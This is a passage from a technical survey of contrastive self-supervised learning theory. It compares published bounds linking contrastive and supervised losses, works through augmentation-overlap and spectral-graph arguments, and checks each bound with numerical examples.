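Bao, Nagano and Nozawa (2021), in *On the Surrogate Gap between Contrastive and Supervised Losses*, had also derived a bound without a collision penalty. They describe an earlier bound by Zhang's group as of similar order in the number of negatives. Zhang and colleagues disagree, arguing that Bao, Nagano and Nozawa's proof applies a reversed form of Jensen's inequality twice, which leaves a constant error of $2\log\cosh 1$, about 0.87, however large $M$ is. For unit vectors at a temperature of 1 and many classes, that error is nearly as large as the gap between the rescaled loss for guessing, which is 0, and the best possible loss, which is about −1.

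The table compares the bounds for equally common classes. The rows for Arora and for Ash use hinge or logistic losses, while the last two use the rescaled cross-entropy.

| Source | Upper bound on the supervised loss | As $M$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | $\frac{1}{1-\tau_M}\left(L^{\neq}_{un} + c'\frac{M}{K}s(f)\right)$, for tasks with at most $M+1$ classes | Explodes |
| Nozawa and Sato | $\frac{1}{v_{M+1}}\left(2L_{\text{InfoNCE}} - \mathbb{E}\log(1+\text{Col}) - 2d(f)\right)$ | Roughly constant |
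| Ash and colleagues | $\frac{2}{1-\tau_M}\cdot\frac{2(K-1)H_{K-1}}{M}\left(L_{un}-\tau_M\right)$, with $H_n = 1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$ | Falls, then explodes |
| Bao and colleagues, as Zhang and colleagues restate it | $\bar L_{\text{contr}} + 0.87$ | Constant error |
| Zhang and colleagues | $\bar L_{\text{contr}} + e/\sqrt M$ | Error vanishes |

Even the last bound is on the loss, not the accuracy. Suppose an encoder sends each of 1,000 classes to its own point on the sphere, with the points as far apart as possible. The mean classifier is then always right, but without the rescaling its cross-entropy is 5.9, compared with 6.9 for guessing. A lower temperature would widen this gap but would also make the exponentials vary more, so the estimate would need more negatives for the same precision.

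### Two crops of one photograph

Real positive pairs violate conditional independence. If one crop of a dog photograph shows black fur on snow, the other crop probably shows black fur or snow too, and knowing that the class is "dog" doesn't account for this similarity. HaoChen and colleagues also object that the pairs used in practice are heavily correlated.

The proof then fails at its first step. For a fixed view $x$, the average of $f(x^+)$ is the mean over views of that photograph, which may be far from the class mean. Zhang and colleagues show what remains if the two views merely have different labels with probability at most $\alpha$. The upper bound becomes

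$$\bar L_{\text{mean}}(f) \le \bar L_{\text{contr}}(f) + \frac{e}{\sqrt M} + 4\sqrt\alpha + 2\sqrt{V_f}$$

where $V_f$ is the variance within classes, the average squared distance of a representation from its class mean. For the encoder in Proposition 6, which puts each image at a random point, the contrastive loss is about −1 and the variance about 1. The bound is then about 1 even with $\alpha=0$ and unlimited negatives, which is worse than the 0 of guessing. To rule out such encoders, a theory needs another reason for the variance to be small, such as augmentation overlap.

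Two other papers weaken the assumption. *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models* (Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu, 2021) allows the views to share any information, but requires each view alone to predict the label almost as well as both together. Suppose the mean squared difference between the prediction from either view and the joint prediction is at most $\varepsilon$. Averaging the prediction from $x^+$ over the partners that $x$ could have gives a prediction that depends only on $x$, and its mean squared difference from the joint prediction is at most $4\varepsilon$.

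A linear probe can also predict this average well if the representation encodes enough of the ratios that measure how much more often $x$ and $x^+$ occur together than they would by chance. Contrastive training can estimate these ratios, and the average is a weighted sum of them over many possible partners. The shared background does not hurt the prediction here, provided the representation has enough capacity to encode both the background and the class.

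*Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2020) considers other hidden variables alongside the class. Two crops of a dog photograph may be nearly independent once we know the breed, lighting and background as well as the class. The paper's theory concerns methods that predict one part of the input from another. Under this weaker independence assumption, the best prediction is a linear function of the probabilities of all combinations of hidden values. If the average targets for these combinations are linearly independent, a linear probe can recover the probabilities and add them up by class. This requires the target to have at least as many dimensions as there are combinations. The theory also covers approximate independence, which adds an error term.

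### A supervised loss close to the contrastive loss

In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025) compare two losses without needing to assume anything about how views depend on each other. The first is the ordinary contrastive loss with the positive removed from the denominator. The second, which they call the negatives-only supervised contrastive loss (NSCL), uses labels to remove all same-class images from the negatives, but its positives are still two views of one image.

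For $K$ classes of equal size and any encoder, they prove that

$$L_{\text{NSCL}}(f) \le L_{\text{contr}}(f) \le L_{\text{NSCL}}(f) + \log\left(1+\frac{e^2}{K-1}\right)$$

The two losses differ only by the same-class terms in the denominator, and there is one such term for every $K-1$ others. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so each exponential lies between $1/e$ and $e$, and a same-class term is at most $e^2$ times as large as any other. The two losses therefore differ by at most 0.60 for 10 classes, 0.07 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000.

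These figures assume a temperature of 1. For a temperature $T$, the same argument holds with $e^{2/T}$ in place of $e^2$, so for 1,000 classes the bound is 0.05 at $T=0.5$ and 13.1 at $T=0.1$, which is too large to show that the losses are close.

A more basic limitation is that the bound holds for every division of the images into $K$ equal classes, including a random one, so it can't explain why training finds dogs and lorries instead of arbitrary groups. Luthra, Yang and Galanti prove that the encoders that minimise NSCL map each class to a single point, but an encoder with nearly minimal loss may not come close to doing this. For example, the encoder that puts each image at a random point has chance accuracy, but with 1,000 classes, 2,048 dimensions and very many images, its NSCL is only about 0.001 above the minimum at $T=1$.

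In their experiments, the measured gap between the losses did shrink as the number of classes grew, and it stayed below the bound throughout training. The difference in accuracy didn't shrink in the same way. With 100 labelled images per class, the linear probe scored as follows:

| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary contrastive training | Training with NSCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.3% | 95.6% |
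| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| mini-ImageNet | 100 | 72.9% | 81.3% |

Ordinary training greatly reduced the directional variance ratio, which measures spread along the line between two class means. But NSCL also compressed the classes in other directions.

Similar losses don't have to produce similar representations, so Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared the trained supervised and self-supervised encoders. They started both from the same weights and used the same batches and augmentations. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two encoders' tables of similarities between images, and equals 1 if the centred tables match up to scale. Galanti and Luthra (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning Supervised Learning*, report CKA values from 0.81 to 0.93 after 300 passes over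 the data, for two network architectures and three datasets, with the highest values on CIFAR-100.

The two networks' weights grew far apart even while their representations stayed similar. CKA was higher with more classes and at higher temperatures, but fell when training continued for a long time. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti also prove a lower bound on CKA that reproduces several of these trends, though they say it can become vacuous after the first few passes in large-scale training.

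The result of this comparison depends heavily on the choice of supervised loss. After 1,000 passes over Tiny-ImageNet, the CKA between ordinary contrastive training and NSCL was 0.87. Between ordinary contrastive training and standard supervised contrastive training, which also pulls different images of a class together, it was 0.043. Removing same-class negatives therefore changes the representation little, but this doesn't extend to supervised training in general. CKA is also a poor guide to probe accuracy here, since the probe scored 44.6% after ordinary contrastive training, 45.8% after NSCL and 48.7% after standard supervised contrastive training.

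## How can aligning views of one image group images of the same class?

Two photographs of different dogs, one on a beach and one in a garden, differ in almost every pixel, but a crop from each might show little more than a dog's head. Huang and colleagues use a similar example to explain how classes form clusters when every positive pair comes from a single photograph. Alignment pulls all views of each photograph towards its own head crop. If the network gives the two similar crops similar outputs, the photographs end up close together, even though training never paired them.

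This mechanism explains why the spread within each class would be small, which the bound for two crops of one photograph left unexplained.

### From one shared crop to a whole class

Suppose first that the two head crops are the same crop $v$. If the embeddings of any two views of the same image are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, every view of either photograph has an embedding within $\varepsilon$ of $f(v)$. By the triangle inequality, the embeddings of any view of one photograph and any view of the other are then at most $2\varepsilon$ apart.

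Two dogs with no view in common can still be connected through other photographs, like the French bulldogs of HaoChen and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues draw a graph whose points are images, with a link between two images that share a view. They assume that the graph of each class is connected, so that some path joins any two images of the class. Let $a$ be a view of the first image on a path and $b$ a view of the last, and let $v_1, v_2, \dots$ be the shared views in between. Then

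$$\|f(a)-f(b)\| \le \|f(a)-f(v_1)\| + \|f(v_1)-f(v_2)\| + \dots + \|f(v_{D-1})-f(b)\| \le D\varepsilon$$

because each of the $D$ steps joins two views of one image. The two dog photographs are the case $D=2$.

The variance within a class is no larger than the average squared distance between two random members. It is therefore at most $D^2\varepsilon^2$, where $D$ is the largest number of steps needed within any class. Substituting this into the bound with the variance term gives Theorem 10 of Zhang and colleagues:

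$$\bar L_{\text{mean}}(f) \le \bar L_{\text{contr}}(f) + 2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt\alpha + \frac{e}{\sqrt M}$$

As before, $\alpha$ limits how often the two views of a pair have different labels, and $M$ is the number of negatives. A matching lower bound has $(2+D\varepsilon/2)D\varepsilon$ in place of $2D\varepsilon$, so the two losses stay close. The theorem doesn't apply to the encoder in Proposition 6 because its images share no views, so there are no paths between them.

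### What the bound is worth in numbers

Let $D=2$, $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\alpha=0.001$ and $M=4096$. The three extra terms are then 0.20, 0.13 and 0.04, which add up to a slack of about 0.37. With ten equally common classes, guessing has a rescaled loss of 0. The ideal encoder, which maps each class to its own point and places the points as far apart as possible, has a loss of about −0.93. The slack is about 40% of the gap between these two losses. If an encoder reaches a contrastive loss of −0.93, the theorem guarantees a classification loss of at most −0.56, which is better than guessing. At a contrastive loss of −0.3, the upper bound is about 0.07, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the encoder beats guessing.

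These values are generous, since $\varepsilon=0.05$ means that every pair of views has a cosine similarity of at least 0.99875, and $D=2$ means that every two images of a class share a view. If $D$ counts links between images instead of steps between views, a path has one more step than it has links, and the slack in this example rises to about 0.47. Long chains make the bound uninformative, because ten steps at $\varepsilon=0.05$ contribute 1.0, which is more than the whole distance from chance to the ideal.

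A positive $\alpha$ also conflicts somewhat with aligning every pair. Suppose a single view can come from both a cat photograph and a dog photograph. Every cat view and every dog view is then within a few steps of it. If there is at most one intermediate image between any two images of a class, all cats and dogs lie within 0.3 of each other, but with ten classes, the ideal distance between two of them is about 1.5. The theorem remains true, but the contrastive loss on its right-hand side cannot be near its ideal value. So the theorem is most useful when no view connects two classes, or when alignment fails for the few views that do.

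This bound, like the earlier ones on the cross-entropy, gives little information about the number of errors. Huang and colleagues bound the error rate of the nearest-centroid classifier directly.

### Views that are similar but not identical

Crops from different photographs rarely match pixel for pixel, so Huang and colleagues require only that they be close. They define the augmented distance between two images as the distance between their most similar views:

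$$d_A(\bar x,\bar x') = \min_{x\in A(\bar x),\; x'\in A(\bar x')}\|x-x'\|$$

Here $A(\bar x)$ is the set of all views of $\bar x$, including the unaltered image. If one of the two dogs is a husky, the closest pair of head crops may have similar shapes but different colours. Colour distortion can remove this difference too, making the augmented distance much smaller. Adding an augmentation can never increase this distance, because the minimum is then taken over more views.

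An augmentation is a $(\sigma,\delta)$-augmentation if each class has a main part that contains at least a fraction $\sigma$ of the class's images, and any two images in the main part have an augmented distance of at most $\delta$. Huang and colleagues call the augmented data more concentrated when $\sigma$ is larger or $\delta$ is smaller. They also assume that images of different classes never produce the same view.

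To turn similar inputs into similar outputs, the encoder must not change too abruptly. The theory assumes that it is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that the distance between two outputs is at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. Consider two images in the main part of a class, and suppose that the outputs for all views of each image are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The closest views of the two images are at most $\delta$ apart as inputs, so their outputs are at most $L\delta$ apart. Every other view of either image has an output within $\varepsilon$ of the output for that image's closest view. The outputs for any view of the first image and any view of the second are therefore at most $2\varepsilon+L\delta$ apart.

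This argument requires every two images in the main part to be directly close, so it doesn't use chains, but it combines easily with the chain argument. If a path has $n$ links, each between images with an augmented distance of at most $\delta$, the views at its ends are at most $(n+1)\varepsilon+nL\delta$ apart. Allowing chains would bring more of each class into the main part but make the distance within it larger.

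### The condition on class centres

Tight classes are not enough if their centres coincide. Theorem 1 of Huang and colleagues therefore adds a condition on the centres (centroids) $\mu_k$. Let $R_\varepsilon$ be the probability that a random image has two views more than $\varepsilon$ apart, and let $p_{\min}$ be the frequency of the rarest class. For representations of length 1, define

$$\rho = 2(1-\sigma) + \frac{R_\varepsilon}{p_{\min}} + \sigma(L\delta+2\varepsilon), \qquad \Delta = 1-\min_k\|\mu_k\|^2$$

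If every two different centres satisfy

$$\mu_k^\top\mu_\ell < 1-\rho-\sqrt{2\rho}-\frac{\Delta}{2}$$

then the nearest-centroid error is at most $(1-\sigma)+R_\varepsilon$.

The argument does not cover images outside the main part, which have probability at most $1-\sigma$, or badly aligned images, which have probability $R_\varepsilon$. The condition ensures that the classifier classifies all other images correctly, so the error is at most the sum of these two probabilities.

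The condition comes from considering a well-aligned image $\bar x$ in the main part of class $k$. Most of its class lies within $2\varepsilon+L\delta$ of $f(\bar x)$, and the rest can at worst point in the opposite direction, so $f(\bar x)^\top\mu_k \ge 1-\rho$. This means $f(\bar x)$ is at most $\sqrt{2\rho}$ from its own centre, so $f(\bar x)^\top\mu_\ell \le \mu_k^\top\mu_\ell+\sqrt{2\rho}$ for any other centre. The nearest-centroid rule also compares the lengths of the centres, which accounts for $\Delta/2$. When the condition holds, the rule assigns $\bar x$ to class $k$.

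If every pair of images in a class shares a view and alignment is perfect, then $\rho$ and $\Delta$ are both 0. Each class is then a single point, and the classifier makes no errors as long as these points differ. Requiring the points to differ is much weaker than requiring uniformity.

The condition quickly becomes strict as $\sigma$ falls. If everything else is perfect and the centres have length 1, then at $\sigma=0.9$, $\rho$ is 0.2 and the cosine between any two centres must be below about 0.17. At $\sigma=0.8$, it must be below about −0.29, which is impossible for five or more classes. The squared length of the sum of $K$ unit vectors is $K$ plus the $K(K-1)$ cosines between them. Since this cannot be negative, the largest cosine is at least $-1/(K-1)$, or −0.25 for five classes. This bound approaches 0 as $K$ grows, so with very many classes $\sigma$ must exceed about 0.866.

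The term $R_\varepsilon/p_{\min}$ is just as restrictive, because all the badly aligned images could belong to the rarest class. With 1,000 equally common classes, and everything else again perfect, at most about 27 in 100,000 images can be badly aligned.

But the classifier can succeed when the condition fails. Suppose each of ten classes has its own point on the sphere, with all ten points mutually perpendicular, and each class has 80% of its images at its own point and 20% at the next class's point. The cosine condition for $\sigma=0.8$ fails, yet the nearest-centroid classifier correctly classifies exactly the 80% of images at their own class's point. Its error is therefore $1-\sigma$, which is what the theorem guarantees when the condition holds. Much of the condition's strictness thus comes from the proof.

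### From average to uniform alignment

Both theorems require every pair of views to be well aligned for most images, but training minimises the average loss over pairs. An encoder could have a low alignment loss and still place a few unusual crops of every photograph far from the rest. If those are the crops that different photographs share, they no longer connect the photographs.

Huang and colleagues close this gap with Theorem 2. They divide the augmentations into $m$ discrete ones, such as a set of possible crops, and continuous ones with $n$ adjustable settings, such as the strength of a colour change. Each setting ranges from 0 to 1, and $\Lambda$ is the product of two Lipschitz constants, so that changing the settings by a distance $t$ moves the representation by at most $\Lambda t$. Then

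$$R_\varepsilon \le \eta(\varepsilon)\sqrt{L_{\text{align}}(f)}, \qquad \eta(\varepsilon)=\inf_{0<h<\varepsilon/(2\sqrt n\,\Lambda)}\frac{4\max\{1,m^2h^{2n}\}}{h^{2n}(\varepsilon-2\sqrt n\,\Lambda h)}$$

The proof divides the range of augmentation settings into small cubes with side $h$. The representation hardly changes within a cube, so if one pair of views is far apart, all pairs from the same two cubes are nearly as far apart. These pairs make up a known share of the average distance. For discrete augmentations, each pair has its own share. If an image's worst pair of views is far apart, the average distance between its views is therefore noticeable too, and Markov's inequality turns this into a bound on the fraction of badly aligned images.

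The constant $\eta$ can be very large. With one continuous setting, $\Lambda=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and at most 30 discrete augmentations, the best $h$ is $1/30$ and $\eta$ is 108,000. To guarantee that at most 1% of images are badly aligned, the alignment loss would have to be below $10^{-14}$, whereas unrelated views have a loss of about 2. More settings make the bound worse, because $\eta$ grows at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-(2n+1)}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The theorem shows that good enough alignment makes $R_\varepsilon$ small, but its bound is too loose to be useful at practical losses.

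### How InfoNCE separates the centres

Alignment doesn't separate classes, so this has to come from the rest of the loss. Huang and colleagues analyse InfoNCE with one negative and a temperature of 1. Apart from the alignment part, the loss is then

$$L_{\text{sep}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\log\left(e^{f(x_1)^\top f(x_2)}+e^{f(x_1)^\top f(x^-)}\right)$$

Consider two equally common classes, each already at a single point, and let $c$ be the cosine between the points. Half of the negatives come from the same class as $x_1$, so

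$$L_{\text{sep}} = \tfrac12\log(2e)+\tfrac12\log(e+e^c)$$

This falls from 1.69 when the classes coincide ($c=1$) to 1.41 when they are opposite ($c=-1$). Half of the negatives come from the same class and contribute a constant, because alignment and shared views have already fixed their positions. The loss from the other half falls only if the classes move apart.

Theorem 3 extends this to classes that are not perfectly tight:

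$$\mu_k^\top\mu_\ell \le \log\left(\exp\left\{\frac{L_{\text{sep}}(f)+\kappa}{p_kp_\ell}\right\}-e^{1-\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the frequency of class $k$. The error term is $\kappa=s^2+2s+2R_\varepsilon$, with $s=2\varepsilon+L\delta+4(1-\sigma)+4KR_\varepsilon$, so it vanishes for perfect concentration and alignment. The proof replaces individual representations with their class centres, which costs $\kappa$, and then discards the contributions of all other combinations of classes.

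Discarding them makes the bound very loose. For two opposite, perfectly tight classes, the right-hand side is about 5.6, although no cosine can exceed 1. A moderate lack of concentration also outweighs the effect. At $\sigma=0.9$, with everything else perfect, $\kappa$ is 0.96, while the difference between coinciding and opposite classes was only 0.28. The exact calculation for tight classes is better evidence than the general inequality that InfoNCE separates centres.

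This separation depends on the logarithm and exponentials in InfoNCE. Suppose the loss instead added a multiple of the plain average of $f(x_1)^\top f(x^-)$, which equals the squared length of the mean representation. An encoder could minimise this term by sending half of the classes to one point and the other half to the opposite point, so that alignment is perfect but many class centres coincide. InfoNCE is lower when the centres are apart. For four equally common classes, $L_{\text{sep}}$ is 1.41 with two classes at each of two opposite points, and 1.35 with the four classes at points as far apart as possible. Huang and colleagues connect this with the observation that uniformity gets worse at high temperatures, since InfoNCE approaches the linear version as the temperature goes to infinity.

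### How the Barlow Twins loss separates the centres

The Barlow Twins loss compares output coordinates instead of images, so it is less obvious why minimising the loss should push class centres apart. The loss pushes the $d\times d$ correlation matrix $F=\mathbb{E}[f(x_1)f(x_2)^\top]$ towards the identity $I_d$, where each coordinate of $f$ is scaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

The diagonal part controls alignment. Since each coordinate has variance 1, the alignment loss equals $2\sum_i(1-F_{ii})$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Lemma 4.1 of Huang and colleagues:

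$$L_{\text{align}}(f)\le 2\sqrt{d\,L_{\text{diag}}(f)}, \qquad L_{\text{diag}}(f)=\sum_{i=1}^d(1-F_{ii})^2$$

The full matrix controls the centres. If every class is a single point, $F$ equals $\sum_k p_k\mu_k\mu_k^\top$. Let $G$ be the $K\times K$ matrix with entries $\sqrt{p_kp_\ell}\,\mu_k^\top\mu_\ell$. Expanding the squares shows that

$$\Big\|\sum_k p_k\mu_k\mu_k^\top-I_d\Big\|^2=\|G-I_K\|^2+d-K$$

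The left side measures how far the coordinates are from being uncorrelated, and the right side measures how far the centres are from being perpendicular. The two sides are equal up to a constant, so removing correlations between coordinates also separates the classes.

Theorem 4 allows for imperfect classes with an error term $\kappa'$. For representations of length $\sqrt d$,

$$\mu_k^\top\mu_\ell\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{p_kp_\ell}\left(\|F-I_d\|^2+\kappa'-\frac{d-K}{2}\right)}$$

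If this upper bound meets the condition of Theorem 1, the nearest-centroid error is at most $(1-\sigma)+\sqrt2\,\eta(\varepsilon)\,(d\,L_{\text{diag}})^{1/4}$. The corresponding guarantee for InfoNCE is $(1-\sigma)+\eta(\varepsilon)\sqrt{L_{\text{align}}}$.

Theorem 4 again guarantees less separation between class centres than an encoder can achieve. With ten equally common classes and nine coordinates, an encoder can reach a loss of 0 by placing the classes at ten evenly spread points, which gives every two centres a cosine of −0.11. Theorem 4 guarantees only that this cosine is at most 1.11, which is true of any cosine.

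A deeper problem arises when there are more coordinates than classes ($d>K$). If every class were perfectly tight, $F$ would have rank at most $K$ and could not equal $I_d$. Conversely, if the loss reached 0, the average squared length of the centres would be at most $K$, while every representation has squared length $d$. With 10 classes and 2,048 coordinates, the centres' average would be at most 0.5% of $d$, so nearly all the variation would lie within classes and the condition of Theorem 1 could not hold. The guarantee therefore depends on the shared views keeping the loss well above 0, and a lower Barlow Twins loss is not always better for the guarantee.

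### Reusing the argument with a different loss

*Learning a Flow to Self-Supervised Representations* (Jiao, Ma et al., 2026) combines the same grouping argument with another way of separating classes. The method chooses a set of well-separated points on the sphere in advance and assigns each image to a region around one of them, without using labels. Both views of the image get the same target. A second network learns the velocity that would carry each representation along the sphere to its target. Training adjusts both the encoder and this second network to minimise the velocity error plus the alignment loss. Only the encoder's backbone is kept after training.

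Their error bound has the same two parts as Theorem 1 of Huang and colleagues, namely $1-\sigma$ for images outside the main parts and a term for badly aligned images. To control the second, Jiao and colleagues assume a finite set of $N$ equally likely augmentations. For each image, the largest squared distance between two views is at most the sum over all $N^2$ ordered pairs, or $N^2$ times the average. Markov's inequality then gives

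$$R_\varepsilon\le\frac{N}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{L_{\text{align}}(f)}$$

The factor $N$ comes from turning average alignment into uniform alignment. With 1,000 augmentations and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the alignment loss must be below $10^{-12}$ to guarantee that at most 1% of images are badly aligned.

This requirement can be partly relaxed. If two views of an image are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, every third view must be far from at least one of them. The average squared distance for that image is then at least $\varepsilon^2/N$, so $R_\varepsilon\le N L_{\text{align}}/\varepsilon^2$. In the same example, a loss of $10^{-7}$ is now enough, which is 100,000 times larger than before but still very small.

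Jiao and colleagues also bound the distance of an image from its class centre in a more direct way. A well-aligned image in the main part is within $L\delta+2\varepsilon+2(1-\sigma+R_\varepsilon/p_{\min})$ of its centre, so the classifier is right whenever the centres are more than twice that far apart. With everything except $\sigma$ perfect, the centres have to be more than $4(1-\sigma)$ apart. For centres of length 1, the two arguments allow the following cosines:

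| $\sigma$ | Cosine must be below: Huang and colleagues | Cosine must be below: distance bound of Jiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| 0.80 | −0.29 | 0.68 |

At $\sigma=0.8$, the requirement that was impossible to meet for five classes becomes easy to meet. But the full theorem of Jiao and colleagues is stricter, because it also has to derive the separation of the centres from the training loss.

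It does this in three steps. A small velocity error means that the second network carries the representations to nearly the chosen distribution. An additional assumption then matches each class to one of the separated regions. Finally, the second network can stretch distances by at most a factor $e^{L_v}$, where $L_v$ limits how much its velocities differ between nearby points, so classes that end up apart must have started apart. If the chosen points are at least $\Delta_C$ apart and each region has radius $r$, the theorem requires

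$$e^{-L_v}(\Delta_C-2r)>4L\delta+8\varepsilon+12(1-\sigma)$$

$\sigma$ must exceed about 0.88 for ten classes, even with the best possible points and everything else perfect, including $L_v=0$. If $L_v=1$, it must exceed 0.95.

The second step relies heavily on its assumption, because matching the overall distribution does not by itself identify classes. Half of the dogs and half of the lorries could fill one region while the other halves fill another. Jiao and colleagues assume that the mixing of classes between regions is at most a constant times the remaining mismatch between the distributions, and give a geometric condition under which this holds. Huang and colleagues do not need such an assumption because they derive the separation from the loss itself, although their inequalities are too loose to confirm it numerically.

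The method reached a linear-probe accuracy of 61.4% on ImageNet after 100 epochs, compared with 60.1% for SimCLR with the same network. The probe used the backbone's output, whereas the theorem concerns nearest-centroid error on the projection head's normalised output, so these results don't test the bound directly.

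## How does the graph of shared views bound the probe's error?

The grouping arguments above depend on two extremes, the longest path between two images of a class and the worst-aligned views of an image. A single isolated photograph breaks the assumption that each class is connected, even though it hardly affects accuracy. HaoChen and colleagues work with averages instead. They build a weighted graph from how often views link images, and bound the linear probe's error rate by two properties of that graph. Their theorem applies to a loss they derived from the graph, which is similar but not identical to InfoNCE.

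### Views as points of a graph

The points of the population augmentation graph are all the views that the augmentation can produce from any image in the distribution. (In the graph of Zhang and colleagues, the points are images.) The weight of the link between $x$ and $x'$ is the probability of drawing exactly these two views as a positive pair:

$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\left[p(x\mid\bar x)\,p(x'\mid\bar x)\right]$$

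Here $p(x\mid\bar x)$ is the probability that the augmentation turns the image $\bar x$ into the view $x$. The weights sum to 1, and the total weight at $x$, $w_x=\sum_{x'}w_{xx'}$, is the probability of drawing $x$. The weight between a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog is practically zero, because no photograph produces both.

The normalised adjacency matrix $\bar A$ corrects these weights for how common each view is:

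$$\bar A_{xx'} = \frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}}$$

Suppose the graph has $m$ connected components. Then $\bar A$ has the eigenvalue 1 exactly $m$ times, and we can choose the $m$ eigenvectors so that each is nonzero on only one component. A few weak links between the components push some of these eigenvalues slightly below 1 and blur the eigenvectors, which then act as soft clusters. Classical spectral clustering forms a matrix whose columns are the top eigenvectors and clusters its rows, each of which gives the coordinates of one point. HaoChen and colleagues use the same rows as representations and train a linear probe on them instead.

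The parts can be finer than the classes. If each dog breed forms its own part, a probe can recognise dogs by adding up the eigenvectors of the breeds. The same representation therefore works for any task whose classes are unions of parts.

In the two-bit example, the graph has four equally likely points, one for each combination of the class bit $A$ and the background bit $B$. Its eigenvectors are the constant, $B$, $A$ and $AB$, with eigenvalues 1, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.52. Two views of an image differ in $B$ with probability 0.095 and in $A$ with probability 0.18, so the graph splits more easily into light and dark backgrounds than into cats and dogs.

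### From the graph to a contrastive loss

Nobody can compute the eigenvectors of a matrix that has a row for every possible crop. HaoChen and colleagues therefore convert the eigenvector problem into a loss that training can estimate from random pairs. Let $F$ be a matrix with a row $u_x$ of $d$ numbers for each view. By a classical theorem on low-rank approximation, the sum of squared entries $\|\bar A-FF^\top\|^2$ is smallest when the columns of $F$ are the top $d$ eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Any rotation of these columns does equally well. Substituting $u_x=\sqrt{w_x}\,f(x)$ and expanding the square gives

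$$\|\bar A-FF^\top\|^2 = \text{const} - 2\sum_{x,x'}w_{xx'}\,f(x)^\top f(x') + \sum_{x,x'}w_xw_{x'}\left(f(x)^\top f(x')\right)^2$$

The constant depends only on the graph. Since $w_{xx'}$ is the probability of a positive pair and $w_xw_{x'}$ is the probability of two independent views, both sums are expectations. Together they form the spectral contrastive loss:

$$L_{\text{spec}}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

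Like InfoNCE, the loss rewards agreement between the two views of a pair and penalises similarity between unrelated views. The penalty is a squared inner product, so it is lowest when the embeddings of unrelated views are perpendicular rather than opposite. *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) calls this loss a well-established theoretical surrogate for InfoNCE.

A little algebra shows how the loss relates to alignment. Let $C=\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x)^\top]$ be the $d\times d$ matrix of average products between output coordinates. The second expectation equals $\|C\|^2$, and therefore

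$$L_{\text{spec}}(f) = L_{\text{align}}(f) + \|C-I_d\|^2 - d$$

The spectral loss is the alignment loss plus a penalty on coordinates that duplicate each other or have the wrong scale, much like the losses in Barlow Twins and VICReg. A collapsed encoder has perfect alignment, but its loss is never below −1. The lowest loss a $d$-dimensional encoder can reach is minus the sum of the squares of the top $d$ eigenvalues. In the two-bit example, this is −1 for one dimension, −1.66 for two and −2.07 for three. The first dimension holds the constant function and the second holds the background, so the encoder needs a third to represent the class bit.

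The minimiser $f$ is the matrix of eigenvectors with each row divided by $\sqrt{w_x}$ and the columns scaled and mixed. Neither change affects which predictions are available to a linear probe, which computes the class scores $f(x)^\top B$ for a matrix $B$ and picks the largest. Dividing a row by a positive number divides all the scores for that view by the same number, so the predicted class stays the same. If an invertible matrix $Q$ scales and mixes the columns, the probe $Q^{-1}B$ gives the original scores. The argument about rows requires a probe without an intercept, but the constant function among the features can serve as the intercept.

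### The assumptions and the theorem

The theorem first assumes that views preserve the label, meaning that some classifier can guess the original image's class from a single view with an error of at most $\alpha$. (Zhang and colleagues instead use $\alpha$ for the probability that two views have different labels.) The guesses for two views of one image then differ with probability at most $2\alpha$, so links between views with different guessed classes have little total weight.

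It also assumes that the graph has few clusters. The conductance of a set of views is the probability that a view's partner lies outside the set, given that the view lies inside. For divisions of the graph into $i$ parts, $\rho_i$ is the smallest possible value of the largest conductance among the parts. The assumption is that $\rho_{m+1}\ge\rho$, so every division into $m+1$ parts has at least one part with conductance $\rho$ or more. Intuitively, the graph has at most $m$ natural clusters, and any further division cuts through a well-connected one.

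Finally, the set of allowed encoders must contain a minimiser of the population loss. Theorem 3.8 then states that if $d$ is at least twice the number of classes and greater than $2m$, the probe's error is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho^2}\right)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides a constant and a factor logarithmic in $d$. The error is measured after the vote over all views of an image. The two views need not be independent given the class, and the number of possible views doesn't appear in the bound. HaoChen and colleagues also extend the result to finite samples, at the cost of terms that depend on the network.

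The appendix contains a sharper version with explicit constants. Let $\gamma_{d+1}$ be the largest eigenvalue of $\bar A$ whose eigenvector doesn't fit into the representation. The error on single views is then at most

$$\frac{4\alpha}{1-\gamma_{d+1}}+8\alpha$$

and the vote at most doubles it, because a wrong vote requires at least half of an image's views to be wrong. With $\alpha=0.001$ and $\gamma_{d+1}=0.9$, the bound is 4.8% for single views and 9.6% after the vote. With $\gamma_{d+1}=0.99$, it is already 41% for single views. Views that preserve the label are therefore not enough; the eigenvalue gap $1-\gamma_{d+1}$ also has to be much larger than $\alpha$.

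By a version of Cheeger's inequality, the gap is at least of order $\rho^2$, the square of the conductance, up to the logarithm. The square is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose 100 images form a ring, and each image produces one of two views with equal probability, sharing one with each neighbour. Cutting the ring in half gives a conductance of 0.01, but the gap is only about 0.001. A ring twice as long has half the conductance and a quarter of the gap. Long chains therefore weaken this bound more than the bound of Zhang and colleagues, whose slack grows only in proportion to the length of the path. By contrast, if every image could produce every view with equal probability, the gap would be 1.

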